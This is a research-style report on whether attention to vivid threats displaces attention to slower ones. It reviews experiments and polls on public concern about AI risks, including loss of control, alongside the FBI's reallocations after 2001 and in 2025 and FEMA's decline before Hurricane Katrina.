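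Each participant in the main groups read five headlines with their opening lines. One group read only about existential threats from AI, another only about immediate risks, and a third only about AI's benefits, while a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi started from real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the groups' texts would differ only in subject. Across the experiments, participants rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes are within ten years, and how large the impact would be.

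As expected, the existential headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If worry about existential risk distracted individual readers from immediate harms, the same headlines should have lowered their concern about those harms. The table gives the headlines' effects on that concern. The P value is the probability of a result at least that far from zero if the headlines made no difference, and Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it upwards because they tested many hypotheses.

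| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Effect of existential headlines | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
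| Impact if they occur | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they occur | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven estimates are positive, and the only clearly significant one points to worry about one threat increasing worry about another. The seventh is a fall of 0.42 in the second experiment, which just missed the usual 0.05 threshold for significance after adjustment. The fall did not recur in the third and largest experiment, where the figures imply a 95 per cent range from about −0.2 to +0.4. A fall as large as 0.42 is therefore unlikely, although a small one remains possible. The article's title is a little stronger than its results, which show no consistent distraction. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying only that debate about distant dangers does not automatically make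 people less alert to current ones.

Participants also began with a high level of concern about AI's immediate harms. In the third experiment, they rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them, regardless of what they had read.

But the experiments tested whether worry is limited, and the COVID-19 studies suggest that attention is more limited than worry. A participant who read five headlines about extinction did not miss any about bias as a result, whereas a newspaper reader might if the editor had room for only one AI story. Rating scales also let people rate every threat as serious. Hoes and Gilardi collected some rankings and petition signatures in the earlier experiments, but their published test of distraction uses the ratings. Participants also answered within minutes of reading, so the results cannot show what months of such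 coverage would do.

### Whether present harms draw concern away from loss of control

The opposite direction matters more for the oversight of slow AI risks. Reading about AI-run hacking might make people worry less about losing control of AI later. Hoes and Gilardi could have tested something close to this, because one of their groups read only about immediate risks and also rated existential ones. On the distraction question, their article analyses only the effects of the existential headlines, but the data are public, so another researcher could make the comparison. The match would still be imperfect, because the article's examples of immediate harm include bias, misinformation and job losses, which are less dramatic than an attack on a hospital, and its long-term risk is catastrophe, not a gradual handover of decisions.

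No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have filled this gap. The closest is *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), which tested campaign messages about AI. In October 2025, 1,063 Americans saw sets of four messages, drawn from a list of 18, and chose which would make them most and least likely to act, for instance by signing a petition. Messages about jobs scored highest on average, and those about children also did well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction, a form of misuse, did moderately well, and existential risk came last. This suggests that a campaign about loss of control would struggle to compete with one about a nearer threat. It does not show that hearing about the nearer threat makes anyone care less about loss of control, because the method made people choose between messages.

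Trippenbach and colleagues also present some evidence that attention spreads from one threat to another. Google searches for "AI extinction" rose in August 2025, at the same time as a much larger rise in searches about AI and suicide, which followed news of the death of a 16-year-old in California. They regard the smaller rise as a by-product of the larger one, which would mean that a shocking present harm led a few more people to look up extinction. Searches for "AI regulation", previously close to zero, also rose. The evidence is thin, because search data are volatile, as Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge, and don't show why people searched.

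They also argue that campaigners could produce such a spillover on purpose. Public anger about chatbots and children might lead to compulsory testing before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, and officials could later use the same powers against catastrophic risks. They concede that the effort might produce only age limits on chatbots. Even if the plan worked, it would probably do less to address gradual loss of control than other long-term risks, because auditing an AI model before its release does not show how far thousands of organisations have come to depend on AI, or whether they could still manage without it.

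Evidence about agencies is scarcer than evidence about the public. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, treats Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but notes that it leaves open the effect on institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention. *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI* covers people in government, through surveys in 2022 and 2023, but officials' opinions of AI don't show how their offices used staff. A more useful experiment would have some officials read about a hacking incident, then ask all of them to divide a team among several AI risks. It would need one version with a fixed number of staff positions and another with extra positions, to distinguish displacement from dilution.

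### Has concern about loss of control fallen?

The Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that campaigns on AI, was credited in 2026 with finding that public concern about loss of control fell from 67 per cent to 36 per cent in two years, but its own account of its research does not support this. The press release for the foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) describes a single survey of more than 10,000 people and lists no such fall among the main findings. Trippenbach and colleagues, some of whom work for the foundation, report that about 2,000 people were surveyed in each of five countries, all in June 2025.

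One survey cannot measure a change over two years, so at least one of the two percentages must come from another source, presumably with a different question and sample. Nobody can treat the gap as a trend without knowing both questions. Trippenbach and colleagues in fact describe concern about loss of control as "holding steady" at around 60 per cent. Their figure has a milder version of the same problem, because it combines a British government survey from 2023 with the foundation's own from 2025.

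Wording alone can change such figures considerably. Verasight's *People worry about losing human oversight of AI* reports that 85 per cent of 1,509 American adults polled in the summer of 2025 were at least somewhat concerned about "loss of human oversight in AI use". Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans* reports that 69 per cent in the same poll were concerned about "AI dominating humans". The shares who were very or extremely concerned were 58 and 41 per cent respectively. Depending on the question and the level of concern counted, the same poll could therefore supply a headline figure of 85 or 41 per cent, a wider gap than the one in the claim about the Seismic Foundation.

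The phrase closer to gradual loss of control has the higher figure, possibly because "human oversight" sounds like an ordinary safeguard, such as a person checking a loan decision. Respondents may not have been worried about society losing the ability to steer AI.

More recent polling suggests that fears about AI coexist. GZERO Media (2026) reported in June on a poll in several countries in which job losses, loss of human control and misuse by bad actors were all among the most common concerns. The results look very different when people have to choose between concerns. When JUST Capital asked Americans who support a pause in AI development what they would most want the pause to address, 20 per cent chose AI safety, loss of control or harm by AI, about as many as chose data privacy and security. In the Seismic Foundation's survey, according to Trippenbach and colleagues, people ranked AI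 as a whole below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. A minister who cut an office studying slow AI risks might therefore hear few complaints from voters, even though most of them tell pollsters they are concerned.

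## FBI investigators moved to terrorism and immigration

The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) has twice this century moved a large part of its workforce to a new priority, first to terrorism after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and then to immigration in 2025. Agents log how they spend their working time, and federal prosecutors count the cases each agency sends them. Unlike polls and speeches, these records show what happened to the work agents left in the first move.

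Much of that work was investigating fraud. A year's worth of small bank frauds is far less salient than one terrorist attack, and the public has little way of noticing when investigators stop pursuing them. However, fraud is not a slow risk in the way that gradual loss of control over AI is, because each case has a victim and a date.

### What the FBI planned and what its agents did

In May 2002 the FBI's director made counterterrorism and counterintelligence the bureau's top two priorities and formally moved more than 500 agents to terrorism-related work. By fiscal year 2004, the FBI had taken 1,143 agent positions away from drugs, violent crime, white-collar crime and other traditional crimes, according to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *The External Effects of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Reprioritization Efforts* (2005). The number of agents actually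 working on those crimes fell by almost twice as much, from 6,664 in 2000 to 4,474 in 2004. Headquarters had told field offices to leave no terrorism matter unaddressed, and the offices kept borrowing agents from criminal squads to comply.

The staffing plan was especially misleading about white-collar crime, as the audit's figures show.

| FBI work on white-collar crime | 2000 | 2004 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
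| Agent positions, all white-collar crime | 2,460 | 2,342 | −5% |
| Agents actually working on it | 2,385 | 1,882 | −21% |
| Agents working on financial crime | 1,641 | 1,335 | −19% |
| Financial-crime cases opened | 17,402 | 10,463 | −40% |
| Financial-crime cases sent to prosecutors | 6,794 | 4,193 | −38% |
| Agents working on bank frauds under $100,000 | 111 | 20 | −82% |

The plan made the cut in white-collar crime investigations look small, but the fall in cases probably exaggerates the loss of effort. In August 2002 the FBI changed its dollar thresholds so that agents worked mainly on large frauds, which take longer to investigate than small ones. However, some prosecutors said that the FBI had moved its experienced fraud investigators to counterterrorism and that the quality of its cases had suffered.

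The FBI cut some kinds of criminal investigation much more than others. Drug investigations lost about 550 of the 674 positions that the FBI had permanently moved by mid-2004, according to *FBI Transformation* (2004), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. The FBI chose drugs partly because the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) already worked on them full time. Corporate fraud gained agents between 2000 and 2004. The accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom had drawn attention to it, and the FBI ranked it first among financial crimes. Public corruption had slightly fewer agents in 2004 than in 2000, even though it was the bureau's top criminal priority, and the FBI reversed the decline only in 2005.

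The FBI's field agent positions, not counting supervisors, rose by about 7 per cent between 2002 and 2004. Work on traditional crime fell in absolute terms even as the FBI grew, so other work displaced it rather than just reducing its share of the total.

The director's transfers and the rule about terrorism leads were both explicitly responses to the attacks, which is strong evidence that the attacks caused most of the fall. They do not fully explain the roughly 30 per cent fall in the number of agents on bank robberies, because the FBI had adopted a policy of doing less about bank robberies in March 2001, six months before the attacks. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General found that much of the extra work on terrorism in the first weeks after September 11 came from overtime, so other programmes at first lost less than the jump in terrorism hours suggests. The overtime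 could not last, and in 2003 the FBI was using 845 more agents on terrorism than it had planned and 879 fewer on other crimes, according to the Inspector General's *The Internal Effects of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Reprioritization* (2004).

Some of the lost capacity may have come back. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Bureau of Investigation and Terrorism Investigations* cites an estimate that Robert Mueller, then the FBI's director, gave to Congress in 2011. He said that the bureau had 10,000 agents on the streets before the attacks, with 30 per cent of them working on national security, and that it had since gained 4,000 agents and split them all evenly. By these round numbers, a decade of hiring had brought the number of agents on criminal matters back to 7,000, though their share of the total had fallen from 70 to 50 per cent.

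White-collar prosecutions did not recover when the FBI's headcount did. TRAC, a research centre that obtains Justice Department records, estimated in *Slump in FBI White Collar Crime Prosecutions* (2013) that prosecutions recommended by the FBI in 2013 would be 45 per cent lower than ten years earlier. TRAC also gives more exact totals of 11,097 agents in 2001 and 13,812 in 2012. Applying Mueller's percentages to these totals gives a drop in criminal investigators from about 7,800 to 6,900, which is much too small to explain the fall in prosecutions. Either the remaining agents worked on other crimes, or they and the prosecutors chose fewer and larger cases.

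### Whether other agencies filled the gap

GAO concluded in 2004 that the data were "inconclusive" about the effect on traditional crime enforcement across the whole federal government. Consistent with the figures above, it found that the FBI itself was doing less. Between 2001 and 2003 the number of white-collar matters that the FBI sent to federal prosecutors fell by 23 per cent, from 6,941 to 5,331. Other agencies, including the Postal Service, the Secret Service and the tax authorities, sent 875 more, an increase of 15 per cent. That made up for a little over half of the FBI's decline, and the federal total fell by 6 per cent.

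For other crimes the gap was smaller or did not exist. Drug referrals from the FBI dropped by 39 per cent, but the total from all agencies dropped by only 2 per cent. Violent crime referrals from all agencies rose by 29 per cent despite a decline at the FBI, mainly because the federal firearms agency sent far more.

Totals can hide a gap in one type of crime. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General found that almost nobody had replaced the FBI on bank fraud. Federal agencies sent prosecutors 4,000 bank-fraud matters in 2000 and 2,299 in 2004, and the FBI accounted for 1,700 of the 1,701 fewer matters. It had supplied 81 per cent of these cases before the attacks, and no other federal agency had the authority to investigate the same range of financial crimes. With drugs, by contrast, a specialised agency was already handling most of the cases. Displacement does the most damage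 where one office covers a risk nearly alone, as would happen if a government gave the study of a slow AI risk to a single team.

Only 106 of the 1,231 state and local agencies that answered the Inspector General's question about white-collar crime said the FBI's change of priorities had hurt their own investigations. In interviews, though, several local officials said many bank frauds were now going unaddressed because their departments lacked the money, skills or legal authority to take them on. These findings are compatible, because a police department that never investigated complicated frauds would not notice any change in its own work when the FBI stopped investigating them.

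GAO acknowledged the limits of its data. It counted referrals less than three years after the September 11 attacks, and many of those cases had begun before them. The number of white-collar cases that the FBI opened had already fallen by 32 per cent, more than its referrals had, which suggests that referrals would fall further. GAO could not judge the quality or complexity of the cases, or know which ones the FBI would have pursued with more agents. It also had no measure of how much white-collar crime occurred, only of the government's response to it. "Inconclusive" was a fair description of this evidence, but it does not mean that there was no effect.

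Accounts from individual offices can instead overstate the decline. In the Los Angeles Times' *FBI Shift Crimps White-Collar Crime Probes*, a former supervisor recalled about 185 agents in the Los Angeles office working on white-collar crime, public corruption and civil rights, and had heard that only about 75 were left, a cut of nearly 60 per cent. The Inspector General's time records show that the number of agents working on financial crime in that office fell by 21 per cent. The two figures cover different categories and could both be right, but the larger one relies on a secondhand count from someone who had already left.

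### How Nguyen compared areas

These counts cannot establish whether less enforcement led to more crime. National fraud figures cannot either, because the recovery from recession, the housing boom and the growth of online commerce after 2001 could also have affected fraud. Nguyen (2021), in *The Effectiveness of White‐Collar Crime Enforcement*, therefore compared places within the United States. The attacks changed the FBI's priorities everywhere, but some of its 56 field offices moved much more of their effort to counterterrorism than others.

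An office may have given up more fraud investigators because fraud in its area was already falling, so the number it gave up is not a reliable way to rank the offices. Nguyen (2018) needed something that predicted the size of the shift but did not depend on local fraud, much as Eisensee and Strömberg needed the Olympic Games. *The effectiveness of white-collar crime enforcement*, the dissertation behind the article, used the Muslim population of each area. The Nation's *We're in the Midst of a White-Collar Crime Wave* explains that this works because, after the attacks, FBI offices counted local Muslims and mosques to set informal quotas for terrorism cases. The measure reflects where the FBI decided to look for terrorists, not where terrorists actually were.

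The method, called difference-in-differences, takes the change in the areas with a strong shift and subtracts the change in the areas with a weak one. Suppose two offices each send prosecutors 100 fraud cases a year before 2001. Afterwards the office with the strong shift sends 60 and the office with the weak shift sends 85. The estimated effect is

(60 − 100) − (85 − 100) = −25 cases.

The first subtraction removes permanent differences between the two areas, such as one having more banks. The second removes anything that affected both equally, such as a national recession. These numbers are invented, but Nguyen follows the same steps in comparing areas across the country.

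Nguyen first compared enforcement across field offices. White-collar referrals fell significantly more at offices that shifted more of their attention to counterterrorism. Nguyen then compared crime itself. Counting FBI cases would have made a fall in enforcement look like a fall in crime, so Nguyen instead used instances of wire fraud, suspicious activity reported by banks and other financial institutions, and stock trades that looked like insider trading. All three rose more in areas where the FBI had turned further away from white-collar crime.

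This kind of comparison cannot give the national total. Offices with a weak shift also lost some fraud investigators, so the attacks would have caused part of the 15-case drop in the example, and the estimate of 25 would be too low. The comparison could instead overstate the effect on crime if some fraudsters moved from well-policed areas to neglected ones, because that would widen the gap between areas without increasing fraud nationally.

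The conclusion depends on the assumption that fraud and enforcement would have followed parallel trends in both kinds of area if priorities had not changed. Similar trends before 2001 would support this assumption but not prove it, since something other than the FBI might have affected the areas differently afterwards. Large Muslim communities, large banks and stock traders all tend to be in big cities. If the end of the technology boom tempted more traders in big cities to cheat, insider trading would have risen there whatever the FBI did. Banks also came under pressure after the attacks to report suspicious transactions, and if those in big cities responded more strongly, their reports would have increased even if fraud had not. Three different indicators support the same conclusion, which makes it more credible because a single alternative explanation would have to fit all of them.

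The Inspector General's figures show that the pattern holds on average but not in every field office. New York has one of the country's largest Muslim populations, yet the number of agents working on financial crime in its office rose from 120 in 2000 to 125 in 2004. In Phoenix, the number fell from 28 to 14. New York is also the centre of the financial industry, and the FBI was giving priority to corporate fraud, so the office may have had good reasons to keep its investigators.

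Nguyen proposes deterrence as the explanation, meaning that people commit more fraud when they are less likely to face prosecution. A federal prosecutor similarly told GAO that criminals seemed to know the FBI had raised its thresholds and were passing counterfeit cheques for amounts just below them. The result may apply better to misuse of AI than to gradual loss of control, where nobody is waiting for overseers to shift their attention.

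Whether the reallocation was a mistake also depends on how many attacks the reassigned agents prevented, which Nguyen did not measure. Officials affected by the cuts often defended them. James Sheehan, who ran the criminal division of the FBI's Los Angeles office, admitted to the Los Angeles Times that some cases worth prosecuting might be going uninvestigated, but still called the shift "the right thing to do". The drawbacks became harder to dismiss during the financial crisis. GAO's *Balancing Fighting Crime versus Terrorism*, written at that time, notes that Congress was by then asking whether the FBI could redirect enough people to investigate corporate fraud.

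### The move to immigration in 2025

Before Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, 279 FBI employees worked on immigration-related matters. By September there were more than 6,500, according to bureau records in The Intercept's *FBI Redirected a Quarter of Staff to Target Immigrants* (2026). The number had reached 1,390 six days after the inauguration, 2,941 the next month and more than 5,700 in May.

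These figures count employees, and it is unclear from the records how many were special agents, the FBI's trained investigators. The headline's "quarter of staff" refers to the 9,161 people, out of about 38,000, who worked on immigration at any time between the inauguration and early September. An expert The Intercept interviewed thought the September figure included anyone who spent at least an hour of the day on immigration.

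Data that Senator Mark Warner obtained from the FBI are more useful, because they cover only agents who spent at least half their time on immigration. The Washington Post's *A quarter of FBI agents are assigned to immigration enforcement* reports that about 3,000 agents did so, nearly a quarter of the total, and that the share reached 40 per cent or more in the largest field offices. That equals between 1,500 and 3,000 full-time agents, before adding those who spent less than half their time on immigration. Traditional crime lost 2,190 between 2000 and 2004, so the two moves were roughly similar in size, but the move to immigration took less than a year.

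The agents came from work on cybercrime, drug trafficking, terrorism and counterintelligence, among other duties. Several of these areas had gained staff after 2001, and cybercrime investigators would be the ones to look into AI-run hacking. The reassigned agents helped Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the main deportation agency, find and arrest people who were in the country illegally. From August, the FBI also sent more than 100 agents a night to help fight local crime in Washington, and people familiar with the city's field office said other cases had slowed down.

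The administration denied that security had suffered. Attorney General Pam Bondi told senators that agents were keeping Americans safe and that many of the people they removed had committed violent crimes. FBI Director Kash Patel said that arrests in drug trafficking and counterintelligence cases had risen from the same period a year earlier. If so, the bureau had not stopped that work. But arrests are a poor measure of long investigations, because an office can make more of them for a while by finishing old cases and opening few new ones. In 2004, GAO had warned of a similar delay in its referral figures.

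After the United States bombed Iran in June 2025, the FBI discussed returning at least a couple of thousand agents to counterterrorism and cyber threats, partly because of the strikes, according to sources cited in *FBI plans to shift agents from immigration enforcement to counterterrorism* (Faulders, Levine and colleagues, 2025). Agents in the field had worried for months that those threats were getting too little attention. At least some agents did go back, according to the expert in The Intercept, but more employees were working on immigration in September than in May. Either the return was small or brief, or the FBI replaced the people who left.

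Evidence about the consequences is still weak. Bantz (2026), in *Feds' White Collar Crime Enforcement 'Retreat' Raises Alarms*, reports that in 2025 fines for violations of money-laundering rules fell by 54 per cent and investigations of tax schemes by 63 per cent, as federal agents moved to immigration. These figures cover much more than the FBI. One or two very large penalties can change a year's total for fines, and an administration less interested in financial crime might have brought fewer cases even if no agents had moved. A comparison like Nguyen's would be more convincing, and might be possible because field offices differed widely in 2025.

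### An attack and a presidential order

Terrorists killed nearly 3,000 people on American soil in 2001, which gave the FBI good reason to think the threat was greater than it had assumed. The attack also led the government to reorganise its disaster agencies. The new evidence of the threat justified moving agents to counterterrorism, though whether 2,190 was the right number is open to dispute.

No comparable event preceded the change in 2025. A president who had campaigned on deportation took office, and the FBI told agents across the country to help carry it out. Elected leaders are entitled to rank threats differently from their predecessors, even without new evidence. But the theory that vivid events crowd out slower risks explains little about this case, apart from the plan to move agents back after the strikes on Iran. Similarly, if work on a slow AI risk is cut soon after a hacking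 incident, the cut could come from an order that was planned before the incident.

Additional funding also had different effects in the two cases. After 2001, Congress paid for thousands of new agents, and if Mueller's estimate is right, the number working on criminal cases eventually recovered. In July 2025, Congress approved an additional $170 billion for immigration and border enforcement, which should have reduced the need to borrow FBI staff. Two months later, the bureau still had more than 6,500 people on immigration work.

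## Disaster preparedness between September 11 and Hurricane Katrina

Nguyen needed an elaborate comparison of field offices to find signs that fraud rose after the FBI moved its investigators, but a hurricane tests an agency more directly. Hurricane Katrina struck the Gulf Coast on August 29, 2005, almost four years after September 11, and the federal response was slow and disorganised. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which was in charge, had by then spent two and a half years inside a department that Congress had created to fight terrorism. Emergency managers had complained throughout that the department was dismantling FEMA, and two congressional inquiries examined whether they were right.

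### FEMA before 2001

President Jimmy Carter created FEMA in 1979 by combining more than 100 programmes, according to the Hoover Institution. State and local governments have the main responsibility for managing disasters in the United States, and FEMA supported them with money, training and coordination. Emergency managers divide this work into four phases. Mitigation reduces damage in advance, for example by moving houses off a flood plain. Preparedness covers plans, training and exercises. Response is the help people get during an emergency, and recovery comes afterwards. FEMA also had to prepare for nuclear war, which competed with disaster work for the small agency's money and staff.

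Under Ronald Reagan, FEMA gave priority to war and civil unrest. *Using Organizations* (Perrow, 2005) describes a FEMA centre that trained more than 1,000 civilian police to handle riots, and an advanced communications network meant to keep the government running after a nuclear attack. The network took a growing share of FEMA's budget, but it was top secret, so the agency's own disaster staff could not use it. When Hurricane Andrew hit Florida in 1992, FEMA had to buy walkie-talkies from the electronics chain Radio Shack.

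FEMA recovered after 1993 under James Lee Witt, who had run emergency services in Arkansas. He made "all-hazards" planning the agency's guiding principle, which gives capacity useful in any emergency, such as evacuation, shelter and communications, priority over capacity that serves only one kind. In practice, the principle favoured natural disasters. Roberts (2004), in *Reputation and Federal Emergency Preparedness Agencies, 1948-2003*, reports that after Congress repealed the main civil defence law in 1994, nearly $200 million in defence-related funds moved to natural disasters and all-hazards programmes. FEMA also reassigned more than 100 defence and security staff.

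In the 1990s, terrorism was the risk that got less attention. A former civil defence official told Roberts that Witt had twice refused to train local emergency workers for terrorist attacks. Witt said he had asked for the training programme, but the attorney general would not give it up. He also often pointed out that only two of the more than 500 emergencies FEMA handled that decade were terrorist attacks. This count has the same weakness as the comparison of September 11 with a month of road deaths.

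### Inside the Department of Homeland Security

FEMA's decline began before September 11. Early in 2001, the new George W. Bush administration cancelled Project Impact, which helped communities reduce damage from future disasters. In May, FEMA's new director, Joe Allbaugh, who had managed Bush's election campaign, reopened an office that worked mainly on terrorism. Birkland (2009) argues in *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era* that FEMA's authority and reputation were already decaying by that summer.

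In response to the September 11 attacks, Congress created the Department of Homeland Security in November 2002 from 22 agencies, including FEMA, which joined in March 2003. FEMA's director, who had reported to the president, now reported to the department's secretary. In January 2004 the secretary moved many of FEMA's grants for state and local preparedness to the Office for Domestic Preparedness, which had come from the Justice Department and specialised in terrorism. As a result, Perrow writes, three out of four preparedness grants went to counterterrorism. In July 2005 a new secretary, Michael Chertoff, announced that FEMA would lose the rest of its preparedness work. That change took effect only in October, so it did not cause the failures during Katrina in August.

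FEMA's own workforce was also shrinking. *The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA)*, a chapter of the Senate inquiry's report on Katrina, found that between 15 and 20 per cent of positions had been vacant for several years. FEMA's national emergency response teams, which take charge of federal operations at a disaster site, had fallen from between 125 and 175 members each to about 25. Before September 11, these teams met about once a year. After the attacks, they held three or four major exercises before the money stopped.

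Michael Brown, who became FEMA's director in 2003, said that its operating budget had permanently fallen by 14.8 per cent since the merger, and that it had lost a further $80 million in 2003 and $90 million in 2004. Senior officials in the department denied that there had been any real cut. *A Failure of Initiative* (2006), the report of the House inquiry, includes the department's own list of the transfers for those two years. Grouped by purpose, they look like this:

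| Where FEMA's money went (millions of dollars) | 2003 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up and running the new department | 42.6 | 39.4 |
| Audits and investigations of disaster relief spending | 21.4 | 22.0 |
| Preparedness work that moved to other offices | 10.6 | 28.0 |
| A shortfall at the Transportation Security Administration | 5.5 | 0 |
| Total | 80.1 | 89.4 |

Nearly half the lost money paid for the department itself, and a quarter paid for audits. Less than a quarter was transferred to other offices along with preparedness work, some of which had always concerned terrorism. Little of the money therefore moved directly from hurricane preparedness to counterterrorism. Most of the loss was a cost of the reorganisation that the attacks had prompted. Some of it may have been harmless, since the largest item in 2003 was $30.6 million left over from the 2002 Winter Olympics.

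The list leaves out money that FEMA requested and never received. The agency asked for $100 million in 2004 to plan for catastrophes, and another $100 million in 2005 to improve its response teams and plan housing for survivors. The department turned down both requests. Refused requests, like cancelled plans to hire more staff, do not appear in the accounts as cuts.

### Attention at the top

May, Workman and Jones (2008) explain in *Organizing Attention* why a department with a single leader and a clear priority may not act faster than 22 separate agencies. Their theory starts with the demands that politicians make on agencies. Many are routine, such as an order to cut red tape, but a few require an agency to change its priorities. How well the agency responds depends on how it organises its attention. To illustrate this, they traced how much attention federal agencies gave to terrorism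 as it became more prominent in the 1980s and 1990s and then a leading concern after 2001.

They conclude that the Department of Homeland Security faced a "paradox of issue attention". Concentrating authority at the top should let leaders control the content of policy and the speed of decisions. But leaders can consider only a few matters at once, the limit of serial work that Simon described, so they control much less than their formal powers allow.

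FEMA's experience fits the theory. Employees told Roberts that policy changes now had to pass through several layers of the department, whereas FEMA had once gone directly to Congress or the White House. When the department did not return calls about wildfire relief, the chairman of one congressional committee called Witt, who had left office. In June 2004, FEMA's senior field coordinators warned Brown in a memo that the response teams were unprepared and had "zero funding" for training. Brown did not reply, and later said he could not get the money. However, FEMA had also neglected warnings when it was independent. Between 1992 and 2005, 12 studies found problems with its system of disaster reservists.

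*Widespread Policy Disruption* (May, Sapotichne and Workman, 2009), a broader study, found less disruption than the size of the reorganisation would suggest. It examined 25 years of attention and policymaking across several fields that deal with public risks. Terrorism disrupted some of these fields but left others largely unaffected, and it had a fairly muted effect on federal agencies' involvement. The study attributes the limited disruption to the established community of experts and officials in each field. But an agency can stay involved in policymaking while its emergency teams stop training, so the finding does not show that FEMA was still ready for a large disaster.

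### Whether FEMA's reputation protected it

Perrow argues that counterterrorism drew FEMA's money and skills away from natural disasters after 2001, as preparation for nuclear war had done under Reagan. He writes that FEMA's total funding rose somewhat in the two years before Katrina, while its funding for natural disasters shrank. Experienced managers left, some of them for companies that were taking over disaster work. In a union survey, 80 per cent of respondents said that FEMA had become a poorer agency, but only 84 people took part.

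A year before Katrina, Roberts had argued almost the opposite, that FEMA's good reputation for handling natural disasters gave its leaders the power to keep that mission even when the White House wanted a change. His first example is Project Impact, a programme the administration was cancelling when an earthquake shook Seattle. The city's mayor said on national television that the programme had prevented serious damage, and Congress restored its funding.

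The other example is the national plan for responding to emergencies. The White House wanted an entirely new plan, and the first draft, in May 2003, had 53 pages and treated natural disasters as only one of five kinds of emergency. State and local officials objected so strongly that the planners replaced it with an 11-page draft that kept FEMA's existing procedures and added terrorism to them. But that draft did not last, and *The Transformation That Fell Short* (Derthick, 2009) describes the final plan as very hard to understand, with 62 pages of main text and 31 annexes.

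Roberts was far from certain that FEMA would stay strong. He noted that its director no longer reported to the president and that much of the new money for emergency management was solely for terrorism. He expected that it would be several years before anyone could tell whether the agency had withstood these changes.

The two accounts conflict less than they appear to. FEMA kept its focus on natural disasters partly because another office took over the terrorism work and the grants that came with it. FEMA's good reputation helped it defend its purpose but did much less to protect its staff and funding.

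### What went wrong in Katrina

Both inquiries found that FEMA's capacity had declined, as Perrow argued. *A Failure of Initiative* concludes that problems with staffing, training and organisation made a poor performance "all but inevitable" in a disaster of Katrina's size. William Carwile, who led the federal response in Mississippi, happened to have colleagues there from an earlier national team, and he believed that trained teams would have made some difference. The New Orleans team was new, had never trained together and lacked equipment. Comparing the two places is unfair, though, because most of New Orleans was under water. Carwile also never had enough people.

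The decline was hard to see until a large enough storm hit. In 2004, more than a year after joining the Department of Homeland Security, FEMA coped reasonably well with four hurricanes in Florida. In April 2005, four months before Katrina, the president of the association of state emergency managers told Congress that this success rested on older programmes. He feared that FEMA would fail if a similar season came five years later.

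Poor leadership, which had little to do with terrorism, also contributed. Before joining FEMA in 2001, Brown had spent about ten years as a commissioner of the International Arabian Horse Association. Almost nobody in his front office had worked in emergency management, and several of FEMA's leaders had come from political campaigns. FEMA's former head of response said that political appointees were "what killed us". The Senate inquiry found no evidence that placing FEMA in the department was itself a problem, and emphasised the quality of management instead. But it said the department was wrong to take preparedness away from FEMA, a decision the department's leaders made while reorganising to counter terrorism.

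State and local governments failed too. The mayor of New Orleans and his staff did not carry out the city's emergency plan, according to Birkland. House investigators blamed every level of government, according to WUSF's *House Report Cites Failures on Katrina Response* (2006). Birkland and Waterman, in *Is Federalism the Reason for Policy Failure in Hurricane Katrina?*, trace some of the failures to how the United States divides powers between governments, but also point to the national focus on homeland security. Rumours caused further delay. About 1,000 FEMA workers were on their way to New Orleans two days after the storm, but many turned back after hearing reports of violence.

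Finally, Katrina might have overwhelmed even a healthy FEMA. The agency had about 2,500 permanent positions and had to run operations in three states at once. In some respects its response was the largest it had ever mounted. Michael Jackson, the deputy secretary of homeland security, told Congress in 2007 that it was "a delusion" to think FEMA had ever been ready for such an event. Jackson had reason to defend his department, but field coordinators also said FEMA was not organised for very large operations. FEMA never faced a storm like Katrina under Witt.

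Perrow accepts that the storm's size mattered but doubts that it explains the rigid behaviour of many officials. At the New Orleans airport, security staff took canned rations from hungry evacuees because the cans might have contained explosives. Perrow suggests that low morale had led people to follow rules to protect their careers, though he admits he has no research to prove it. At the airport, a precaution against terrorism directly obstructed disaster relief, regardless of what had happened to FEMA's budget.

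The evidence supports a limited version of Perrow's argument. FEMA would probably have struggled with Katrina even without the capacity it had lost since 2001, but that loss made the response worse. The inquiries did not measure how much worse, and only part of the loss came from the new focus on terrorism.

### When all-hazards planning works

All-hazards planning is meant to avoid competition between threats, because an evacuation plan or an emergency radio is useful in both a bombing and a hurricane. In July 2005, GAO auditors found that 30 of the 36 essential capabilities in the Department of Homeland Security's plans for local emergency workers would apply to both terrorist attacks and other emergencies. They concluded from this that the department's planning supported an all-hazards approach.

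The head of homeland security in New Orleans asked to buy inexpensive flat-bottomed boats with grant money so that police and firefighters could rescue people from floods. He told the House inquiry that the request failed because the grants mainly covered preparation for weapons of mass destruction. In Alabama, almost all of the state's 50 or so exercises a year had to include terrorism, although officials there thought natural disasters were much more likely. A former director of the grants office replied that cities could buy equipment for natural disasters if it would also help in a terrorist attack. In 2004 the grants paid for $925 million of communications equipment, which is useful in a hurricane, and $140 million of chemical protection suits, which have little use in one.

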